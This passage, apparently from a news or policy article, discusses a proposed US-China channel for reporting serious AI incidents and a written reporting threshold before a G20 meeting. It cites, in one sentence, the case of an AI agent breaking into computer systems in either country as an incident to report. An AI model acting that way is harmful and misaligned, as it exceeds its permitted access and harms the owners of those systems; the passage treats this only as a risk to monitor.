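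The incident channel would be useful even if both countries kept racing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests it might cover cases where an AI agent breaks into computer systems in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A written threshold for reporting incidents would be stronger evidence of cooperation there than another spoken promise.
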